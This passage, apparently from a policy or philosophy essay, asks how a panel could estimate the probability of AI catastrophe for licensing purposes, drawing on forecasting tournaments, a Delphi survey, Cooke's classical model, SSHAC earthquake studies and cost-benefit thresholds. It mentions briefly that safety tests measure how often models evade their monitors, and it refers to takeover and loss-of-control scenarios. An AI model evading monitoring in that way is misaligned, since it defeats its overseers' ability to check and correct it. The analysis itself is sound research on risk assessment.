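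A first AI panel could fail on reliability and still do well on tendency, if it published forecasts that others could score and its successors learned from its mistakes. But both founders have good reason to insist on reliability. The sceptical founder could fairly object to losing her company over a verdict whose main value was to help later panels improve. The worried founder has an even stronger complaint, because if the panel wrongly declared a system safe, there might be nobody left to learn from the mistake.

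### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute had already tried to improve estimates of extinction risk through discussion. In 2022 it brought together 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts, and 89 experts. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they deliberated in four stages over four months. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Because nobody could wait until 2100 for the answers, the organisers scored long-range forecasts partly by how well participants predicted one another's forecasts.

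Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the estimates are now dated. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. The experts also disagreed widely among themselves, with a quarter giving 12% or more and a quarter giving 0.25% or less.

If a licence had been required whenever the estimated risk was above 1%, the experts' median estimate would have been over the threshold and the superforecasters' under it. Whoever chose which group to consult would in effect have decided whether a licence was required.

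Participants in the tournament discussed their estimates for months and could earn money by persuading others, but few changed their minds. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that went beyond AI. Estlund's argument requires discussion to make people more accurate, whether or not they agree, and the tournament could not measure the accuracy of estimates about 2100. But if most people's final estimates were close to their initial ones, the discussion cannot have made them much more accurate.

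### How many forecasts would expose a bad forecaster

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record cannot show whom to believe, because no realistic record would reveal whether someone exaggerates very small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who predict different sets of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G reports 1% for anything less likely than that, even a one-in-a-million event.

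F is the better forecaster, but for F to have a 95% chance of scoring higher, each forecaster would have to make about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or about a trillion under the Brier score. The logarithmic score uses the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. The Brier score is the squared gap between forecast and outcome.

The numbers are so large because G makes mistakes on only 1% of events, and those mistakes are tiny. If ε is G's floor of 0.01, then F's average advantage is on the order of ε², or 0.0001, on the logarithmic score and ε³, or 0.000001, on the Brier score. Luck makes the scores vary far more than that, with a variance of about 0.1. The random error in an average of N scores is √(0.1/N), so F's advantage exceeds the error only when N is on the order of 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score or 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score.

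The calculation is right for this set-up, but an evaluator could choose a better set-up. If F and G predicted the same events, luck would affect both alike. If all those events also had true probabilities below 1%, every forecast would help to distinguish F from G. Roughly a thousand forecasts would then be enough on the logarithmic score.

An even simpler test would detect gross exaggeration. Someone who gives each of 300 independent events a 1% chance should expect about three to happen. If the true chance of each is one in a million, almost certainly none will happen, an outcome that had only a 5% chance by her estimates.

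Evaluators can therefore detect exaggerated tail risks if they ask about enough rare events. It is much harder to find rare events that resemble an AI catastrophe closely enough for the results to apply to one. That difficulty, which Narayanan and Kapoor also raise, is a stronger argument against relying on track records than their calculation is.

### The scored forecasts

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results, including the probabilities participants had assigned to what AI later achieved.

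| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

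Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Narayanan and Kapoor had advised anyone who took the tournament's risk estimates seriously to prefer the superforecasters' estimates. These results are a reason to doubt that advice, but not a strong one, because there are only four of them and they probably share a cause. Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as weapons and clean energy, the two groups were about equally accurate.

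Individual members of both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy considerably, and there was weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but not the trend rule. This is awkward for a panel that has to be more accurate than its acceptable rivals.

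But the no-change rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. If it were used to predict extinction, it would be right every year until extinction happened. A good score on short-term questions would not make it a sensible way to decide whether to grant a licence.

The institute also checked whether people who did better on the short-term questions gave higher or lower estimates of the long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, so neither founder can cite the better forecasters in support of their view. The next set of questions resolves in 2030.

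### The 2026 Delphi study

A more recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), asked more experts about nearer dates. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025, using three rounds of the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. For each of 24 AI risks, experts in that risk divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years.

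On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if governments and organisations took no new measures. For dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design, they put the chance at 21.5%, or 12% with practical, cost-effective safeguards. Even with those safeguards, they gave every risk at least a 5% chance.

A panel that reported these figures would be far above a 1% threshold, but they need not persuade the sceptical founder. "Catastrophic" included any outcome with more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so she could think an expensive cyberattack quite likely without fearing for the human race. Earlier forecasting tournaments used much stricter definitions, one of which required a death toll in the hundreds of millions, and their estimates for 2030 were between 0.01% and 0.35%.

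Saeri and colleagues describe the averages as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies. The participants specialized in AI risk but had no tested forecasting records, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues.

The experts mostly agreed that the expected severity of the harm was around the middle of the scale. They disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophic harm, and more so for risks without precedents, such as misaligned AI, than for risks with them, such as cybercrime. A licence meant to prevent catastrophe depends on the estimates they disagreed about most.

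The forecasts cover five years, so people can check them in 2030. If the averages are accurate and nobody adds safeguards, about two or more of the 24 risks should have led to a catastrophe by then, counting an event once for each risk it falls under. A count of zero would be evidence against the panel's forecasts but would not refute them, since the outcomes are probably correlated. If governments do add safeguards, nobody will learn what would have happened without them. Any panel whose warnings people heed will have this problem, because it is hard to tell whether a catastrophe was prevented or was never going to happen.

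### What a record on checkable questions can show

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, offer some help in deciding which questions to check. They used language models to break down Lex Fridman podcast guests' statements about AI into premises and conclusions. They then compared optimists with pessimists, looking for the disagreements that gave rise to the others.

On existential risk, 40.1% of the root disagreements were about causes and effects, 25.7% were about forecasts, 19.0% were about current facts and only 11.1% were about values. These percentages are based on the arguments that podcast guests voiced, which may differ from their real reasons. They still fit the founders' case, in which two people with the same values disagree about what AI will do.

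Koçak and colleagues suggest that forecasters can update their predictions as evidence accumulates and that research can narrow disagreements about causes. One of their examples contrasts LeCun with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who believes nobody can guarantee permanent control of superintelligent AI. The two disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, which observers can track year by year. They also disagree about whether other AI systems could contain a disastrous failure, which nobody can fully test without risking the disaster.

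A panel's defenders could therefore ask people to trust it because of the parts that can be checked. The founders' earlier estimates show how much this might achieve. The worried founder put the arrival of superintelligent AI at 80%, its misalignment at 50% and the extinction that might follow at 25%, while the sceptical founder's figures were 20%, 10% and 5%. Suppose evidence gradually brought her to accept his first two figures.

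| What the founders agree on | Her estimate of the risk | His estimate of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1% | 10% |
| An 80% chance that superintelligent AI arrives | 0.4% | 10% |
| Also a 50% chance that it is misaligned | 2% | 10% |

They would then be on the same side of the 1% threshold, although they would still disagree fivefold about the last step. The evidence might equally bring him to her first two figures. His estimate would then fall to 0.5%, and they would agree that no licence was needed. In either case, they could agree on whether the law required a licence without agreeing on the last step, which nobody can check.

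How feasible it is to show that an assessment does better than chance depends on the kind of evidence. Capability forecasts are the easiest to score, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that skill at predicting AI milestones is evidence of future skill at the same task. But they warn that the milestone may not mean much. When they wrote, the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. They agreed with the figure, but only because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams. A panel with a perfect record on such questions could still be wrong about whether superintelligent AI was coming.

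Evaluation results give some evidence about whether today's models misbehave, but the founders' second step concerns systems that do not yet exist. The founders can also agree on a result and disagree about what it means, as Sanders and LeCun do about the attack on Hugging Face.

Incident rates look more promising, because a panel could extrapolate from small events to large ones, as astronomers do with asteroids. It could count the AI incidents that caused $1 million and $10 million of damage, then estimate how often to expect one that causes $1 billion. This might work for the harms in Trahan's bill. But extrapolation is harder for AI than for asteroids, whose behaviour stays the same, because AI systems are becoming more capable every year. Extrapolating to extinction also assumes that large failures will resemble small ones, and the worried founder fears AI because he thinks they will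 not.

A good record would do more to answer the sceptical founder's suspicion that the panel is tilted. A panel that answered "exceeds" regardless of the evidence would probably also exaggerate on checkable questions, for example by forecasting incidents that never happened. If the panel's errors on a few hundred such questions were split evenly between overestimates and underestimates, she would have good reason to be more confident that it was sound. Her confidence might rise above 81%, in which case she would still think the panel more likely sound than tilted after an adverse verdict.

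Honest and careful assessors can still be wrong about a catastrophe, and the tournament found no link between short-term accuracy and any particular view of long-term risk. The machine-learning researcher who doubts that anyone can beat chance on such thin evidence would have to drop that objection to forecasts of what AI models will be able to do in two years. She could still reasonably raise it against a finding that the risk of catastrophe this century exceeds 1%.

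## How structured expert judgment handles disputed probabilities

Governments already act on probabilities that nobody can check directly, such as the chance that an earthquake will shake a nuclear reactor harder than its designers allowed for. Analysts who need such a figure often use structured expert judgment. Two versions are built for experts who disagree. Roger Cooke's classical model tests the experts and gives more weight to those who do well, while the SSHAC process for earthquake hazards relies on organised argument and continuous peer review.

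### How Cooke's model scores experts

An analyst using the classical model asks experts the questions the client needs answered, along with some calibration questions from the same field. The analyst knows the answers to the calibration questions, or soon will, but the experts do not. For each quantity, an expert gives a median, a figure she thinks the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, and a figure she thinks it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

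If her percentages are accurate, about 5% of the true values will fall below her lower figure, 45% between that and her median, 45% between her median and her upper figure, and 5% above it. Cooke and Goossens, in *TU Delft Expert Judgment Data Base*, measure how far the results depart from this pattern:

D = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

N is the number of calibration questions, s₁ to s₄ are the shares of true values that fell in her four intervals, and p₁ to p₄ are the expected shares of 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. D is zero when the two sets of shares match exactly. Her calibration score is the probability of getting a D at least this large by chance if her percentages were accurate. The analyst calculates it from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

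An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so the analyst also calculates an information score that rewards narrow ones:

Information = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ), averaged over the questions

Here rₖ is the fraction of the question's range that interval k covers. An expert's weight is proportional to her calibration score multiplied by her information score, and it is zero if her calibration score is below a cut-off.

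Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo answer ten calibration questions about AI incidents, each with an answer between 0 and 100.

| | Ada | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical lower figure, median and upper figure | 30, 50, 70 | 40, 50, 60 | 48, 50, 52 |
| True values in each of the four intervals | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| D | 0.89 | 2.98 | 15.01 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.002 |
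| Information score | 0.55 | 1.15 | 2.58 |
| Calibration × information | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.005 |
| Weight, with a cut-off of 0.05 | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Cleo gave the narrowest ranges, but six of the ten true values fell outside them, whereas an accurate expert would expect only one to. Ben has a lower calibration score than Ada but makes up for it by being more informative. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, use the same three patterns of hits and misses and warn against reading much into the gap between 0.83 and 0.39, which in their example comes entirely from four median estimates.

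The analyst then averages the experts' probability distributions using these weights. Suppose their answers imply a 2%, 10% and 60% chance, respectively, that AI incidents will cause more than $100 billion of damage in 2030. A plain average would be 24%, but the weighted average is 6%. Cleo received no weight because she was overconfident on the calibration questions, not because her estimate was high. If she had said 0.1%, leaving her out would have raised the average from 4% to 6%.

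### Committing to the method in advance

Cooke derives the model from four principles that he thinks any scientific method of combining experts must satisfy. Scrutability means reviewers can inspect all the data and reproduce the result. Empirical control means the analyst tests experts' estimates against real outcomes. Neutrality means the scoring encourages experts to state their true opinions. Cooke proved that, over many questions, an expert gets the highest expected weight only by doing so. Fairness means nobody judges the experts before their answers are processed.

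In what Cooke and Goossens call "rational consensus", the parties agree to a method before they know its result, and nobody has to adopt that result as a personal belief. Anyone who later withdraws has to show that the method broke a necessary condition that nobody had mentioned. People may also withdraw because the result hurts their interests, but Cooke and Goossens do not count that as rational dissent.

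Cooke similarly requires anyone who accepts the four principles but rejects his model to say what further condition it violates. Hanea and Nane know of nobody who has done so, though they acknowledge that some specialists consider the model inappropriate and that others have proposed different axioms.

For AI, the sceptical founder could meet Cooke's demand within Cooke's own framework. Cooke's model makes sense only if performance on the calibration questions is relevant to the questions the client cares about. Cooke and Goossens say that analysts who cannot find such questions should give up on rational consensus and settle for either a census, which describes the spread of opinion in a field, or a political consensus, which gives equal weight to experts from each interested group.

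### The model's record

Cooke and Goossens report on 45 panels with 521 experts, on subjects such as volcanoes, dams and the spread of radioactive material. They compared the performance-weighted combination with a plain average and with the best single expert on each panel. The weighted combination beat both in 27 panels. In another 15, it was identical to the best expert because one person received all the weight. The plain average came first in one panel and the best expert in two.

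Individual experts tend to be poorly calibrated. Hanea and Nane found that 73% of 322 experts had calibration scores below 0.05. Only 6.7% of the combined judgments in 74 studies, including plain averages, scored that low. Performance weighting was clearly better calibrated than plain averaging in 51% of the 63 studies with at least ten calibration questions, clearly worse in 8%, and not clearly different in the rest. It was also more informative in the vast majority of the 63.

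These comparisons overstate the model's performance, because the analysts scored the combinations on the same questions they had used to set the weights. Hanea and Nane cite other studies that found the same result on questions not used for weighting. They concede that nobody has shown that the better scores led to different decisions.

It is harder to show that people who do well on calibration questions also do well on the client's questions, because clients usually consult experts when the answers are unavailable. One exception was a panel that forecast Dutch property rents. The calibration questions were about office rents in large cities, while the client wanted to know the rents of its own buildings, which became available a year later. When those rents were included in the scoring, the weighted combination had a calibration score of 0.82 and the plain average 0.005, although the plain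 average's medians were slightly closer to the actual rents.

Skill at general-knowledge questions does not predict skill in an expert's own field. Hanea and Nane also cite two studies in which experts who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at estimating how quantities depend on one another. This matters for AI because the estimated probability of catastrophe depends heavily on whether one failure makes others more likely. Weighting experts' answers also cannot help when everyone on the panel is wrong. Four experts on how radioactive material moves through soil scored 0.0001 for calibration, and so did every combination of their answers.

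### The SSHAC process

SSHAC grew out of a disagreement similar to the one over AI. In the mid-1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute each estimated the earthquake hazard at nuclear sites east of the Rocky Mountains. The National Research Council's *Review of Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (1997) reports that the two studies ranked the sites in much the same order, but Livermore's estimates were consistently higher, and some of the averages differed by orders of magnitude.

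Both teams had competent scientists and similar data. A first investigation traced the gap to technical choices, such as the models each team used for ground motion, but could not explain why the teams had chosen differently. Further work at Livermore found that the cause was how the teams had elicited their experts' judgments. Once researchers took this into account, the gap shrank to what the National Research Council called "small factors". Better questioning might also narrow the gap between published estimates of AI risk. It would do less to reconcile the two founders, who are answering the same question and disagree about each step of the argument.

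The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and two other sponsors asked the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to work out how seismic hazard studies should use experts. Under the NRC's current guidelines, *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018), the experts do not have to agree on a number, but the study should represent the "center, body, and range" of technically defensible interpretations. The center is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range is the distribution's upper and lower limits.

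Each participant has a defined role. Resource experts present data impartially, and proponent experts argue for a particular model and defend it against challenge. A technical integration team listens to both, then builds the models for the final calculation and weights each credible alternative. Team members must be willing to criticise models they developed themselves. Peer reviewers follow the work from the beginning and check that the team has considered the relevant views and justified its choices, whether or not they agree with those choices.

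There are four levels of study, and the more demanding ones give the regulator more confidence.

| Level | Who builds the models | Contact with outside experts | Peer review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A small team | None required | At least two reviewers, involved throughout |
| 2 | A small team | The team consults them individually | Reviewers also comment on preliminary models |
| 3 | A team of five or more | They present and debate at workshops | Ideally five reviewers, who question the team in person |
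| 4 | Separate experts or teams, whose models a facilitator combines | As in Level 3 | As in Level 3 |

Under the guidelines, the team also works without seeing the answer. Analysts may run early calculations to see which assumptions matter, but they should show the results only relative to a base case. Otherwise the team might shift its estimate towards a familiar figure, or towards the shaking that the operator's chosen reactor design can withstand. An AI panel could do the same by weighing the competing models before anyone calculated whether they imply a risk above 1%.

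The NRC accepts that nobody can test whether a study has captured the right range, and adds that such a test would make the study unnecessary. Confidence has to come from the team's adherence to the process and the peer reviewers' endorsement. This is easier to accept for earthquakes than for AI, because seismologists can check parts of their models against records of many earthquakes.

### How regulators use a SSHAC study, and what reviewers criticised

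Federal rules require the analysis to address uncertainty about the earthquake a plant must withstand, and the NRC gives a probabilistic hazard study as an example of how to do this. Such a study estimates how often per year shaking at a site will exceed any given level. Operators use it to support a licence application or a safety review. After the Fukushima disaster, the NRC requested information from the operators of every working commercial reactor in the United States, and they reassessed their earthquake hazards using Level 3 studies.

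Regulators attend the workshops as observers, then accept the finished study, accept it with exceptions or reject it. According to the guidelines, rejection of a properly conducted study is "highly unlikely", but following the process does not guarantee acceptance. When new evidence appears, analysts begin with a small Level 1 study and compare it with the old one before deciding whether to replace or revise anything. An AI panel would need a check that takes no more work than this, because a new model might make one necessary every few months.

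The National Research Council panel that reviewed the original SSHAC report liked its use of trained facilitators and separate roles, but was not sure that experts could "truly assess the view of the whole informed community" on every issue. It thought some of the recommended statistics were more sophisticated than the data justified, and suggested that combining experts' views by judgement might be at least as valid as using a formula. It also complained that the committee claimed to have learned from several earlier studies but referred only to the two that had started the dispute.

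The 2018 guidelines partly answer the doubt about assessing a whole community, because the team now has to represent defensible interpretations without having to estimate how many people hold each one. But the aim is not entirely settled. The NRC's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (2024), which adapts the process to other technical subjects, still refers to representing the technical community's views.

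Whichever aim it adopted, an integration team on AI would have great power, because it would decide whether an AI takeover was a defensible scenario at all. If it decided against, it would have to leave the scenario out, since the guidelines forbid giving indefensible models a token weight. Christiano and LeCun could both appear as proponents, so nobody would have to pretend that either was neutral. The founders would therefore argue about who sat on the team instead of which experts to invite.

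### Agreement among experts and acceptability to everyone

Like epistemic proceduralism, Cooke's model and SSHAC let people accept a result they do not believe. Cleo can keep her estimate of 60% and still accept 6% as the panel's answer, much as Estlund's jailer carries out a sentence he thinks is wrong. Cooke's principle of empirical control also serves Estlund's demand for epistemic value, because the parties can see how well the combination did on questions with known answers. SSHAC is closer in practice to Fabienne Peter's view, because it relies on adherence to the process instead of a test of accuracy. Its users would still reject her theory, because they think there is a correct hazard to find.

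Neither method is meant to show that everyone affected has a duty to comply. The parties who commit to Cooke's model are the experts and whoever commissioned the study, and in the 45 panels the clients reviewed and approved the results. In a SSHAC study, the sponsor, such as a plant operator, pays for the work and owns it. Other interested groups may watch the technical discussion at workshops but can speak only in time set aside for observers, and nobody asks whether people living near the plant could accept the procedure.

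Estlund and Cooke also place the burden of proof on different people. Estlund thought that an unproven suspicion about educated voters was enough to defeat Mill's plan to give them extra votes. The sceptical founder might suspect that calibration questions about AI favour people who follow the news over people who understand the technology. If she had committed to Cooke's method, she would have to show that this broke a condition of rational consensus, whereas on Estlund's theory the panel's defenders would have to answer her. Cooke's rule is reasonable for people who have agreed to it, but that is no reason to place the same burden on a developer who hasn't.

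Both methods could still help an AI panel meet Estlund's standard. People outside the field would have more reason to doubt the panel if they had no published test record or hostile peer review to examine.

### Defining the event

Experts cannot usefully compare probabilities until somebody has defined the event. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, but European lawmakers have given no method for calculating it. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) shows that the probability can be low or high depending on how the event is defined. If each conversation with an AI system has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing harm, and people have a billion independent conversations a year, the chance that at least one causes harm that year is about 63%.

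The founders' figures are just as sensitive to the time period and the definition of the event. Spread evenly over the 74 years from 2026 to 2100, the worried founder's 10% comes to about 0.14% a year. A law requiring a licence when the annual risk exceeded 1% would not apply even on his estimate. Congress might instead define the event as a catastrophe caused by one company's models. If twenty companies contributed equally and independently to his 10%, each would account for about 0.5%, and none would need a licence.

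Companies that assess their own products have an incentive to exploit such choices, a practice Gasiola and colleagues call "risk hacking". A company could take the frequentist view of probability, collect very little data, observe no harm and report a risk of zero. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations of probability, which would make it harder for a company to rely on a convenient one.

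But only one estimate can determine whether a licence is necessary. If one were above the threshold and another below it, each founder would insist on the one that suited them. Lawmakers would have to choose the definition for that estimate before the panel reported, including the period, the severity of the harm, whose systems count and what safeguards to assume. The assumed safeguards alone can change an estimate substantially, as they did in the 2025 Delphi survey by Saeri and colleagues.

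### Separating the story from the probability

Even with a clear definition of an event, a panel may not know how it could come about. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that many AI harms have been neither observed nor imagined, so nobody can assign them a probability. They propose that one group write detailed catastrophe scenarios and that insurance underwriters, working independently, estimate each scenario's likelihood and cost. Decision-makers would then combine the results, and the groups would repeat the exercise as they thought of new scenarios.

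The cited precedent comes from terrorism insurance. In 2024, a US government programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb in Atlanta. The scenario specified the street corner, the wind speed, 100 pounds of explosive and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium-137.

Separating the tasks is sensible because, as the SSHAC guidelines warn, people overestimate the likelihood of an event when there is a "good story" behind it, and the author of a story is poorly placed to resist this. The sceptical founder could have more confidence in a takeover estimate if the person who made it had not spent months imagining the takeover. Carpenter and colleagues expect the process to reduce excessive pessimism as well as complacency, because implausible stories would receive low probabilities once someone had to examine them in detail.

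The precedent supports only half of the proposal, though. Insurers in the Atlanta exercise were asked what the bomb would cost them if it went off, but not how likely that was, and the founders disagree mainly about likelihood. Underwriters also have a reason to judge ordinary risks accurately, because their employers lose money when they get them wrong. They would not have that reason when judging the risk of human extinction, because nobody would be left to claim on a policy.

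Adding up the scenarios' probabilities creates another difficulty, because a team that wrote 200 scenarios might produce a higher total than one that wrote 20 simply by having more to add. The higher total would be correct if the extra scenarios were real possibilities that the other team had missed. If the scenarios overlapped, or if the underwriters gave each a small probability out of politeness, the total would be too high. The panel would need someone to check for both problems.

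### Calibration questions for AI

Hanea and Nane say the best calibration questions ask experts to predict results in the same field that will soon become available. Past results in the same field, or upcoming results in a neighbouring one, are acceptable substitutes, and past results in a neighbouring field are a last resort. They recommend at least 15 calibration questions, in the same format as the questions of interest, for a panel with up to 35 questions to answer.

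An AI panel could easily write 15 questions about next quarter's reported incidents, or about how often a new model evades its monitors in a safety test. These would be good calibration questions for forecasting the damage AI will cause next year. They belong to a neighbouring field at best if the panel is estimating the chance that humanity loses control of AI this century. Cooke and Goossens think a problem suits expert judgment only if relevant theories and measurements exist. They give the character of a god as an example of an unsuitable problem. The founders would probably disagree about whether tests of current models are relevant to systems that nobody has built yet.

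The classical model is also poorly suited to yes-or-no questions, such as whether a catastrophe will happen, because it usually deals with quantities. Cooke designed a version for such events, but it needs many more calibration questions, and analysts have rarely used it.

The panel could instead ask about a quantity, such as the number of people AI will kill, and work out the chance that it exceeds some catastrophic level. But the standard test counts only how often the true value falls outside an expert's 5% limits, and a 1% threshold depends on the distribution beyond them. Above the expert's upper limit, the software fills in the distribution up to a cutoff, which it usually sets by extending the range of all the experts' answers by 10%. Whether developers needed a licence could then depend partly on that default.

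Analysts could ask an expert for a figure that she thinks has only a 1% chance of being too low. If she is accurate, the true value will exceed her figure about once in every 100 questions, so a test of 15 questions would reveal very little about her accuracy.

### Who counts as an expert, and how to average them

Unlike seismology, AI catastrophe has no broadly agreed set of experts. The candidates include machine-learning researchers, safety researchers, security engineers and professional forecasters, and the 2022 tournament showed how much a panel's estimate can depend on which of them it consults. Cooke's principle of fairness suggests that the panel could admit candidates from every camp, including those each founder would nominate, and weight their judgments by their performance on the calibration questions.

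This would work for forecasts of incidents next year. For the risk this century, the weights might reflect little more than luck, because the tournament found no relationship between short-term accuracy and long-term estimates. The panel would then have to fall back on a political consensus or a census, which is in effect what the 2025 Delphi survey was.

Falling back on equal weights would favour the worried founder. Cooke's model and most simpler methods use an arithmetic average, and the National Research Council noted of the earthquake studies that such averages give the greatest weight to the largest numbers when estimates span several orders of magnitude. If half a panel agreed with the worried founder's 10% and half with the sceptical founder's 0.1%, the average would be about 5%. Even if the worried half had only a tenth of the weight, the average would be above 1%. A geometric average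 of the two estimates, the square root of their product, would be exactly 1%.

The weight given to an outlier can matter just as much. Cooke and Goossens quote a passage from the original SSHAC report suggesting that one outlier on a panel of five might get a weight of 1/100 instead of 1/5, so that the result represents the wider community. If the outlier said 10% and the other four said 0.1%, equal weights would give 2.1% and the reduced weight would give 0.2%. The sceptical founder would call the lower figure a fair picture of the field, and the worried founder would say that the panel had silenced the only member who saw the danger. The founders would have to choose the weighting rule before they knew which of them the outlier would agree with.

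## Who turns an estimate into a rule

If the panel reports a 3% risk and both founders accept the figure, they still do not know whether anyone needs a licence, because a government cannot decide what to do from a probability alone. A 3% chance that a bridge will collapse is a good reason to close it, even though the same chance of rain is no reason to cancel a picnic. An action threshold, the level of estimated risk above which a rule takes effect, depends on how bad the outcome would be, how much the rule would help and what burdens it would impose.

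### A simple threshold

In cost-benefit analysis, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes, officials put a value on each possible outcome, multiply it by its probability and choose the policy with the best total. Let p be the probability of a catastrophe without the rule, L the loss it would cause, e the share of the risk that the rule would remove, and C the cost of the rule over the same period. The rule is worth its cost on average when:

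p × e × L > C, or p > C ÷ (e × L)

If the rule costs 1 unit and would remove a fifth of the risk of a catastrophe costing 1,000 units, it is worthwhile when the probability of that catastrophe exceeds 1 ÷ (0.2 × 1,000), or 0.5%. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the AI experts' median estimate was 3% and the superforecasters' was 0.38%, so the rule would be worthwhile on the experts' estimate but not on the superforecasters'. If the catastrophe would cost 2,000 units, the threshold would fall to 0.25% and the rule would be worthwhile on both estimates, even though one is about eight times the other.

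| Loss, if the rule costs 1 | Share of the risk removed | Threshold | On an estimate of 3% | On an estimate of 0.38% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 0.5% | Adopt the rule | Reject it |
| 2,000 | 20% | 0.25% | Adopt the rule | Adopt the rule |
| 1,000 | 3% | 3.3% | Reject it | Reject it |

In the last row, both groups reject the rule because it would remove little of the risk. The share of the risk removed, e, is also a factual estimate, and people dispute it as much as the risk itself. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions would probably increase the danger, e is negative and no probability could justify the licence.

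Even at the sceptical founder's 0.1%, a licence that removed a fifth of the risk would be justified if the loss were more than 5,000 times the licence's cost. She might well grant that human extinction would be that bad, but repeat her earlier objections to the 0.1% and to the licence's assumed effectiveness.

The formula also omits things that many people care about, such as risk aversion. With a loss of 1,000, the rule's expected benefit is 0.76 on the superforecasters' estimate, less than its cost of 1. But people buy insurance knowing that the average customer pays in more than she gets back. A government that was similarly risk-averse, and so weighted the catastrophe about a third more heavily, would adopt the rule on the superforecasters' estimate.

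Another question is who pays for the licence and who would suffer in a catastrophe. A few companies might bear most of the licence's cost, while a catastrophe could harm anyone. The British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), found that AI's risks to human rights are particularly acute for already minoritised groups. The committee was writing about current uses, such as profiling prisoners, but a single figure for the loss from a catastrophe would hide the same kind of inequality.

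The formula also treats a violation of someone's rights as just another harm to weigh against the benefits. If jailing the sceptical founder produced slightly more benefit than harm, the formula would favour jailing her. She could fairly reply that the state needs a better reason than that to imprison her. The worried founder could likewise object that companies need a better reason than large expected profits to risk his life.

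### How values enter the assessment

It is hard for experts to supply only the probability and leave everything else to politicians, because of inductive risk, the risk of error in drawing a conclusion from incomplete evidence. *Inductive Risk and the Legitimacy of Non-Majoritarian Institutions* (Fjørtoft, 2023) traces the argument to the philosopher Richard Rudner, who set it out in 1953. Evidence never guarantees that a hypothesis is true, so scientists have to decide how much is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. A technology company can accept weak evidence that a red button gets more clicks than a blue one, but scientists should demand much stronger evidence before they call a food additive safe.

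A panel that had to answer "exceeds 1%" or "below 1%" would face the same choice. Suppose it thinks the probability that "exceeds" is correct is q, and that a false all-clear would be k times as bad as a needless licence. The expected harm is q × k from answering "below" and 1 − q from answering "exceeds". The panel should therefore answer "exceeds" when q is greater than 1 ÷ (1 + k).

If a false alarm and a false all-clear are equally bad, the panel needs to be more than 50% sure before it answers "exceeds". If a false all-clear is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 20%. A panel that was 30% sure would give opposite answers in these two cases from the same reading of the evidence. If a false all-clear were more than 19 times as bad, even the sceptical founder, who is 5% sure, would have to answer "exceeds".

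The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists should report probabilities and let other people decide what to do, rather than accept or reject hypotheses themselves. Fjørtoft gives two answers. The first is that experts are often unsure how uncertain they are, and have to judge that too. The second is that they risk error long before they reach a conclusion, when they choose methods, accept data and rely on background assumptions. In a case made famous by the philosopher Heather Douglas, toxicologists studying dioxins had to decide whether to classify borderline samples of rat liver as cancerous. An AI panel would have to decide whether the attack on Hugging Face was an early loss of control or an ordinary security failure, and the probability it reported would depend on the answer.

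Jeffrey's advice is still worth following as far as possible, because it makes double counting easier to avoid. Suppose a cautious panel started with the sceptical founder's figures of 20%, 10% and 5% and doubled each to be safe. Its estimate would rise from 0.1% to 0.8%. If Congress had already lowered the threshold to 0.5% because catastrophes are so bad, developers would need a licence only because two bodies had each allowed for the same concern. Douglas would also object to the doubling, because she thinks values may influence how much evidence people demand for a claim but may not count as evidence for it.

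### How much democratic input experts need

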